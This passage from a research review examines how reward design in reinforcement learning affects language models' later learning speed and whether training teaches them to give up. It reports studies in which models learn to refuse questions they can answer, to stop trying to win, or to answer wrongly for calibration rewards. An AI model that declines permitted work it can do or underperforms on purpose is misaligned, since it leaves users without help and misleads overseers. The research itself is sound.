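Control also changed what the copies practised. To measure the effect of practice alone, Schulz trained clones to imitate the answers that the copies with control had given, in the same order but without the rewards for each play. The clones gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, and the copies with control gained 3.81 points more.

The clones therefore gained about 88 percent of the benefit in learning speed by imitating answers, without rewards during training. Rewards had still influenced which answers they practised.

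### The same answers with different rewards

The second experiment removed this difference in practice. Schulz wrote the answers for 16 pairs of copies in advance, so both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order. Each update contained eight answers, two of them BA, and exactly two rewards of 1. The rewards always went to the two BA answers in one copy, and to two answers chosen without regard to their content in the other. Schulz did not penalize answering B, because a penalty would have given the second copy a consequence that depended on its answers.

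Each rewarded answer gets an advantage of 6/7 and each unrewarded one gets −2/7, so the pushes have the same sizes in both copies. In the first copy they always favour BA. In the second, any given answer has a one in four chance of a reward, and its average advantage is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac67 - \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac27 = 0$$

The new task was less similar to the old one than in the first experiment. It had three answer options, required three answers in a row, and used a new prompt format and new tokens. Training on it was supervised, and performance was the probability of giving the whole correct sequence. The copies whose rewards had followed the answers gained 8.67 points more over the first eight updates, with an interval from 7.71 to 9.45, and they were ahead in all 16 pairs. (The measure and the time window both differ from the first experiment, so 8.67 doesn't mean an effect twice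 as large as 4.02.)

These copies also started the new task 2.92 points higher. The gain subtracts the starting value, but a higher start can still inflate it. If training multiplied both copies' odds of a correct answer by 20, a copy that started at 5 percent would reach 51 percent, and one that started at 8 percent would reach 63 percent. The second copy would gain nine points more. Schulz acknowledges that a higher start can change how fast the probability rises, and that the second experiment can't separate this from faster learning. That experiment also had no reference copies, so some of the gap could be harm from the random rewards.

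### A forecast from the weights

For the first experiment, Schulz could separate a copy's starting answers from its response to training. For small changes in the weights, a network's outputs change almost linearly:

$$f(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx f(\theta) + J\,\Delta\theta$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. Schulz built a linear model of every copy from its starting outputs and its Jacobian, simulated the new task on the linear model, and saved the predictions before the real training began. The simulations predicted an advantage of 3.08 to 5.39 points, depending on the target sequence, and the observed advantages were 3.27 to 5.39.

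When both twins kept their own starting answers but used the starting model's Jacobian, the predicted advantage fell to between −1.44 and 0.38 points. When the twins swapped Jacobians, the advantage reversed. The advantage therefore came from how far a training step moved a twin's answers, not from the answers it started with.

The forecast doesn't explain how 64 updates made a useful change to the Jacobian. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) may help explain this. It splits the effect of an update on other prompts into two parts, one that depends on how similar the model's internal features are and one that also depends on its output layer. Training the output layer first made later reinforcement learning faster. But Schulz kept the output layer fixed, so any similar benefit must have come from the four layers that changed.

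Schulz's simulation probably benefited from using the new task's rewards. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, proved that a network can score nearly perfectly on popular measures of plasticity that ignore the correct answers, even if it can't learn the target task at all. In their experiments on small regression and image tasks, measures based on the target task's gradients ranked networks more reliably. The Jacobian forecast is likewise a prediction about one task, not a general score for plasticity.

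### Control or just a consistent push

Rewards that depend on the answers push them in the same direction from one update to the next, while random rewards don't. Control over rewards therefore comes with consistent updates in both experiments, and Schulz leaves open whether any training that consistently pushes the answers in one direction would have the same benefit.

The clones suggest that it often would, since imitation pushes consistently toward the chosen answers without using rewards. The yoked copies in the first experiment are evidence against the broadest version of this idea. The penalty pushed them consistently away from B, and their behaviour changed a great deal, yet they learned the new task barely faster than the reference copies. However, that push was weak and noisy, and it worked against the rule they already knew.

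Training an image network on a consistent signal can help it learn later, even if the signal is meaningless. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gave each image a fixed random label, which networks could learn because it never changed. They trained networks on these labels, then on new images. The first round often sped up the second, even after the researchers rescaled the weights to their original size. With a different initial scale and number of labels, the same procedure slowed later training.

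Familiarity with the rule could also explain the result. The model had learned the BA rule before either experiment, so rewards for BA strengthened it, while random rewards and the cost disrupted it. A copy that must learn a new rule from its rewards might not gain the same benefit. Rewarding a sequence the model doesn't already prefer would test this.

### Why the yoked copies weren't harmed

Earlier research on neural networks gave reasons to expect harm from yoked rewards. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues report that networks lose plasticity most reliably when the relation between inputs and targets keeps changing. A yoked copy's rewards have no stable relation to its answers. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) repeatedly assigned new random labels to part of a dataset. Changing 1 percent of the labels at a time did little damage, but changing 10 percent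 made the decline much faster.

Such losses usually take far longer than 64 updates to appear. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) showed a severe loss in a sequence of thousands of image tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained small language models on repeated cycles of eight languages and measured how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Like Schulz, they reset the optimizer between tasks. A model with 5 million parameters got worse at learning Vietnamese from the first cycle on, but even one cycle takes about 76,000 updates. A model with 83 million parameters began to get worse only after the seventh cycle.

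The network's size relative to the task may also have protected the yoked copies. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) found that small networks became worse at fitting new targets after training on a series of earlier ones, whereas networks with about a million parameters for a thousand images became better. Schulz trained 37.7 million parameters on a game with four possible answers. The lack of harm is therefore good evidence about brief training on an easy task, but weak evidence about long training on rewards that follow no rule.

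Long training can reduce plasticity even when the training signal is informative. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate maths solutions. It scored 15.2 percent on MATH-500 after two passes through the data and 15.8 percent after 32, but later reinforcement learning improved the 32-pass version much less. Schulz's clones trained by imitation for only 64 updates and learned faster afterwards, so imitation can evidently help or hinder later training.

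Other work supports Schulz's warning that a model's scores are a poor guide to its plasticity. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B from different points in its original training. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was up to 3 percent worse. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that the model with the lowest loss in original training doesn't necessarily perform best after further training. Both studies compared final performance, whereas Schulz's copies differed in how quickly they reached the same level.

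The theoretical paper *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proves that an agent's control over its environment and its plasticity can be in tension. This is compatible with Schulz's result, which is about control in one period and learning speed in the next. The paper defines plasticity as the environment's influence on the agent, and the tension concerns how to design an agent that has both.

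### Passive learners

Earlier machine learning work had used yoking for a different purpose. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paired two agents on Atari video games. The active agent played, and both learned from the recording. They based the design on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein. In that experiment, one young animal moved around while its partner saw the same things without controlling the movement, and only the active animal developed normal vision.

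The passive agents generally failed to learn the games from the same data their partners learned from. In a stricter version, the passive agent started as a copy of a trained player and learned from the games that player went on to play. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to actions that rarely appear in the data. The network can overestimate the value of such an action, and a passive agent doesn't discover the error because it never tries the action. Replacing 10 to 20 percent of the data with the passive agent's own play substantially reduced the gap between the two agents, and replacing half removed it.

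These passive agents lacked something different from Schulz's yoked copies.

| Learner | Trains on its own actions | Rewards follow those actions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with control, first experiment | Yes | Yes |
| Yoked copy, first experiment | Yes | No, but costs do |
| Copy with rewards for BA, second experiment | No | Yes |
| Copy with random rewards, second experiment | No | No |
| Passive Atari agent | No | Yes |

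A passive Atari agent is most like the copy with rewards for BA, which chose none of its training answers but gained more on the new task than its twin. The results are compatible because the Atari experiment measured performance on the original task, while the language-model experiment measured learning on the next one. Ostrovski and colleagues also used agents that estimate the value of every action and take the one with the highest estimate, so a single overestimate can ruin their play.

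### From button games to real training

Schulz's evidence comes from two small models from one family, with only a few layers trained, on games with a handful of possible answers. The replications are consistent, but they all come from the same paper. The results show that how a trainer assigns rewards can affect later learning in this setting, but not how large the effect would be if all of a model's layers were trained on real problems for thousands of updates.

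Schulz suggests that noisy graders could have a similar effect. A judge model may score the same answer differently on two readings, and a checker may fail for reasons unrelated to the answer, so part of the reward doesn't depend on what the model wrote. The second experiment only compared rewards that always depended on the answers with rewards that never did. Schulz hypothesizes that the benefit for later learning shrinks gradually as rewards depend less on the answers. A trainer could test this in an ordinary reinforcement learning run by randomly reassigning the rewards for a growing share of the prompts, then measuring how quickly each resulting model learns something new.

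## Whether such training teaches a model to give up

A language model could give up in four ways. It could refuse a task it can do. It could correctly report that it can't do a task. It could spend less effort, by stopping early or skipping its reasoning. Or it could become passive within one conversation after several failures.

Training can leave the first three in a model's weights. The fourth comes from the text of the conversation and disappears when someone starts a new one, although training might make a model more prone to it. Refusing to answer and admitting ignorance can look identical in a transcript, because the model says "I don't know" in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the model answer anyway and check whether the answer is right.

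Training that rewards quitting teaches a model to quit in the same way it would teach any other behaviour. Helplessness in the psychologists' original sense, however, would have to come from rewards that didn't depend on what the model did.

### What "I don't know" earns

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. On a prompt the model never solves, a guess, an honest "I don't know" and a false claim of success all earn 0, provided the checker catches the false claim, so the reward doesn't favor any of them over the others.

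On other prompts the reward does select. Let $u$ be the probability that the model says "I don't know", $c$ the reward for saying it, and $q$ the share of its actual attempts that succeed. The earlier formula for the average update to an answer's logit then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \alpha\,u(1-u)(c-q)$$

When $c$ is 0, the update leaves the probability of "I don't know" unchanged on prompts the model never solves and lowers it on all others. When $c$ is 0.1, the update raises that probability wherever fewer than a tenth of the attempts succeed.

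That helps honesty if the model will never solve the prompt, but $q$ measures only what the model can do now. On the hard star graphs that Prakash and Buvanesh used, the success rate stayed at zero until the training set included easier graphs. If the researchers had given a reward of 0.1 for admitting failure, the model might have learned to decline every hard graph before it could solve any.

The model can then keep declining a prompt even after it becomes able to solve it. Suppose it declines 99.9 percent of the time, and training on other prompts has made it able to solve this one at every attempt. Trying now earns far more than declining, but 99.2 percent of groups of eight contain no attempt. In those groups all eight answers earn 0.1, so the group ties. The factor $u(1-u)$ makes the average update 250 times smaller than it would be for a model that declined half the time.

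GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when all the other answers in a group are wrong, a tiny reward for "I don't know" has the same effect as a large one. In the three-answer example, let A be a wrong guess (probability 0.6), B "I don't know" (0.3) and C the right answer (0.1). When the model attempts an answer, it is right one time in seven and gets an average reward of about 0.14, so a reward of 0.1 for B should slightly discourage B. Without the division, the advantages of the B answers in a group of eight add up to −0.06 on average. The division raises that total to +1.1, so training encourages B instead. The total for C is also positive, at +1.7, so training wouldn't immediately stop this model from solving the problem.

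### Ordinary training favours guessing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open-weight models with PPO on competition maths. They tested the models on unanswerable problems, which OpenAI's o3-mini made from solvable ones by, for example, deleting a fact needed for the solution. The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After ordinary training, none of the four declined to answer more than 2 percent of these problems.

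The formula with $c=0$ predicts this. In ordinary training every problem had an answer, so "I don't know" earned less reward than a right answer and the same reward as a wrong one. Because the same parameters serve all prompts, the tendency to answer carried over to problems without a solution.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. Three of the models now declined 73 to 90 percent of the unanswerable test problems. They also declined 70 to 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions, although the training problems were all mathematical. Their accuracy fell by up to 5 points on grade-school maths and by 3 to 10 points on a 40-problem competition. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still declined only 1 percent of the unanswerable maths problems. It may have produced "I don't know" too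 rarely for training to reinforce it.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several reward schemes on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model got right, declined and got wrong. Each scheme's rewards are for a right answer, "I don't know" and a wrong answer, in that order.

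| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Declined | Wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

In the second row, groups that contained only wrong answers and "I don't know" scored 0 throughout, so they contributed nothing to training. Both models still stopped declining questions altogether, because of the groups that also contained a right answer. Qwen had declined almost a third of the questions before training. Afterwards, its share of right answers was 14 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers 18.5 points higher.

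So training that pays only for right answers produces the opposite of giving up, at least on questions where a guess is cheap.

### When quitting pays

When wrong answers get a reward of −1, declining a question has a higher expected reward than attempting it if fewer than half of the attempts would succeed. In the third row of the table, both models got fewer questions right than before training, and far fewer than models trained with the simpler reward. Lucky guesses account for some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

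The habit also spread to other tasks. Llama was trained only on factual questions, but afterwards it declined 28.1 percent of the problems in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, up from 2.1 percent. Its wrong answers fell by 15.1 percentage points, but its right answers also fell by 10.9, so it was declining some problems that it could solve.

Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain wrong answers and "I don't know" but no correct answers, which were common early in training. In these groups, declining always gets a positive advantage. With a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, the model soon declined every question, so all rewards were equal and learning stopped.

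*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could happen on tasks that are always solvable, using mazes in which the goal was reachable. A small network, not a language model, could earn 1 by reaching the goal within 50 steps or a smaller reward $c$ by walking down an open passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0.

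With $c$ at 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO trained the agent to go to the safe square every time within a few updates. RLOO did the same at every tested value from 0.3 up. At 0.2, close to the agent's initial success rate, the agent still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving. At 0.1, it stopped using the safe square. These outcomes follow the sign of $c-q$. The agent learned to quit when quitting earned more reward on average than its current attempts, even though better attempts were possible. Adding an entropy bonus didn't prevent this with either algorithm.

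The same thing happened with a language model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on maths with RLOO and a reward of 0.4 for "I don't know", ended up declining every training problem.

### Silent on questions it could answer

These runs don't directly show that a model still had the abilities it stopped using. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* by forcing the model to answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard factual questions. A right answer earned 1, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer earned $-\lambda$, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The first token of each reply committed the model to answering or declining.

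On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering was 1.000 before training. This fell to at most 0.008 after ten updates and at most 0.00002 by update 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. All three random seeds gave this result.

This is the clearest case of a model refusing what it can do, and Che and colleagues also identified the cause. When they set the advantages from the hard questions to zero in a control run and changed nothing else, the model kept answering the easy ones. The penalties for wrong answers to hard questions had therefore taught it to decline, and shared parameters had spread this effect to the easy questions. In their mathematical model, giving each question its own logit prevents this spread.

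This only superficially resembles the behavior of the dogs, which failed in one apparatus and then stopped trying in another. The model's rewards depended on what it did, and on hard questions declining was better than answering.

A KL penalty might seem to prevent such a collapse, because it pulls the model back toward its original behaviour. Let $p$ be the probability of answering, $v$ the corresponding logit and $v_0$ its original value. For a single question, the average update to $v$ is proportional to

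$$p(1-p)\,\Big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta\,(v-v_0)\Big]$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the expected reward for answering, and the last is the contribution of the KL penalty. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both, so at $p = 0.00002$ neither has any noticeable effect. In the collapsed model, the measured gradient was 0 from the reward and below $2\times10^{-10}$ from the KL penalty, while the reward gradient in the control run was 108.

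So a reward that distinguished between actions caused the refusals, and equal rewards then kept them in place. But the refusals are not always permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering stayed near one in ten thousand for about 6,000 updates. The median then returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65.

### Teaching honest failure

The trainer wants the model to decline only what it can't do. Arora and colleagues replaced the expected reward with

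$$(1-c)\,\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The logarithm divides the gradient of $p_S$ by $p_S$ itself, so the push toward success no longer vanishes when success is rare. They call the method GracefulRL.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on maths problems with five values of $c$, each paired with an instruction ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On recent AIME problems, wrong answers fell from 79.1 percent under the boldest instruction to 8.9 percent under the most cautious, while right answers fell by 3.1 points. By that comparison, about 96 percent of the answers the model withheld would have been wrong, so in most cases it was not giving up on a problem it would have solved.

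The trained model often explained why it was stopping, mentioning the complexity of a problem or the time it had already spent, and writing that it wasn't confident. The prompt had included instructions for declining, and training had rewarded the model for doing so. The explanations can therefore read like discouragement after repeated failure, but they don't necessarily show it.

GracefulRL can still fail because its guarantee is for the exact gradient, which training only estimates from samples. If every sampled attempt at a task ends in quitting, the method gives them all the same weight, and subtracting the mean leaves every weight at zero. In the mazes with $c$ at 0.8, runs with 16 or 32 attempts per update collapsed into always quitting, and only the run with 64 kept some success.

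Other methods adjust the payment for declining to the difficulty of the question:

- KARL pays +1 for "I don't know" if nothing in the group is right, and −1 if something is.
- *TIAR* (2026) pays most for declining when every attempt in the group fails, and nothing when half succeed.
- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on agents that search for information, estimates the model's success rate on each question before this training starts and pays more for declining the harder ones.

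All three can treat a difficult question as hopeless. If 5 percent of attempts succeed, eight attempts will all fail 66 percent of the time, and a rule like KARL's would then give the full reward for quitting. An estimate made before training becomes outdated if the model improves, unless the trainer updates it.

KARL reduces the risk by training on half of the questions with the plain 1-or-0 reward in its first stage. Training can also lock in a habit of never giving up, as well as one of always giving up. When Gao and colleagues used the plain reward for all the questions in the first stage, the model stopped saying "I don't know" and never started again, even though the second stage rewarded that answer. None of its sampled answers contained the phrase, so training had nothing to reinforce.

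Che and colleagues avoid both by requiring the model to answer every question and report its confidence. After training, the software hides answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. Over training, the share of questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent.

### Less effort

A reward for accurate confidence can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly. A common rule subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from 1. A model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence receives 0.79 on average. If it always got the question wrong and reported zero confidence, it would receive 1. Che and colleagues show that an additional reward for correct answers removes this incentive only if its weight is greater than 1.

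Arora and colleagues tested a method in which that weight is exactly 1. The model's accuracy on AIME peaked around update 400 and then fell, while its confidence scores kept improving. At that weight, a model with almost no confidence in its answers gains almost nothing by getting slightly better. This is consistent with the decline but doesn't prove what caused it.

A model can also stop partway through its reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a special token that ends the answer at once and earns a fixed reward. Stopping is the better choice when the expected reward for continuing is lower than that fixed reward. But the token earns the same reward after a thousand steps of reasoning as after one, so this reward alone does not encourage the model to quit before it has worked out whether the problem is hopeless. A length penalty would encourage this, and so would a checker that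 rewards bare guesses, like the one in the geometry run described earlier.

An experiment with Minesweeper provides rare evidence about effort within a single episode. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to uncover squares without hitting a mine. If the model ran out of turns without hitting one, the game counted as neither a win nor a failure, and the model received the reward for a safe fallback.

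| Training | Fallback reward | Won (%) | Hit a mine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (MaxRL) | 0 | 67.4 | 17.0 |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4 | 6.0 |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The RLOO model stopped trying to win. The model trained only on success became more reckless as the game went on, and its errors clustered in the later turns. When winning looks unlikely and a cautious draw earns nothing, only a risky move can earn a reward. Rewarding only wins therefore gives the model no reason to become passive as its prospects worsen. GracefulRL won more games than either model, possibly because learning to play safely kept more games winnable.

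### "Learned incapacity"

One paper, *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025), does describe a deployed model in terms of learned helplessness. It reports an 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial chatbot, which readily analysed other companies but repeatedly said that it couldn't analyse its own provider. Lee calls this learned incapacity and suggests that low rewards for answers on sensitive topics could produce it.

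The data can't show whether that suggestion is right. Lee held the conversations, selected sessions because they contained such refusals, and pressed the chatbot about its contradictions. The paper treats the chatbot's agreement that its behaviour was inconsistent as evidence about hidden rules, but a model under this kind of pressure may agree with almost anything. Lee didn't compare the chatbot with the same model before RLHF, and a system prompt or a separate filter could have produced the same refusals. The paper acknowledges that it can't attribute them to training data, reward models or company policy.

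Refusals also became more frequent as the conversation went on, but so did questions about the provider, so the trend could reflect either growing passivity or the change in topic. A statistical model in the paper doesn't settle which. It assigns a separate hidden value to each of the 86 turns, and Lee chose its smoothing so that turns in which the chatbot described its own role got an average probability of about 0.5. The paper then interprets these probabilities as a sign that the chatbot was in transition between states.

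Training that scores answers on certain topics below refusals gives a reward that clearly distinguishes between the two. So even if the suggested cause is right, it isn't a case of uninformative reward.

### Agents stuck in a trap

In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) compares the behavior of game-playing agents to helplessness. The agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid with a goal worth 10 points and a 5-by-5 trap in the middle. The text gives the penalty for each move inside the trap as 0.1 points, but a figure gives it as 2. A standard agent and one with a curiosity bonus almost never reached the goal, and once inside the trap they stayed there for nearly the whole 500-step episode.

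Like the passive Atari agents, these agents were deep Q-networks, which choose actions by their predicted reward and don't use policy gradients. Their only actions were moves in the four directions, so they couldn't stand still in open space, and what the paper calls "inaction" is movement in a repetitive loop.

Every action in the trap has the same immediate penalty of 0.1 points, but the later consequences differ. With the paper's discounting of later rewards, an agent that stays for the whole episode loses about 10 points. Leaving takes at most three moves, and even an agent that then wanders without finding the goal loses only about 1.3 points in total. The agents had control, and accurate predictions would have led them out, but they failed to learn those predictions.

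Shahid's remedy adds a network that predicts future losses. When this "helplessness" signal gets high inside the trap, the software forces a random move, at most about once every eleven steps. Agents with this addition learned to escape and usually reached the goal. The paper attributes the success to a restored sense of control, but the variable that represents control never reaches the part of the agent that chooses ordinary moves. It only makes further forced moves less likely. The improvement must therefore come from the forced moves, helped by the programmer specifying in the software where the trap is. The paper doesn't include the natural comparison, an ordinary agent that took the same number of extra random moves inside the trap.
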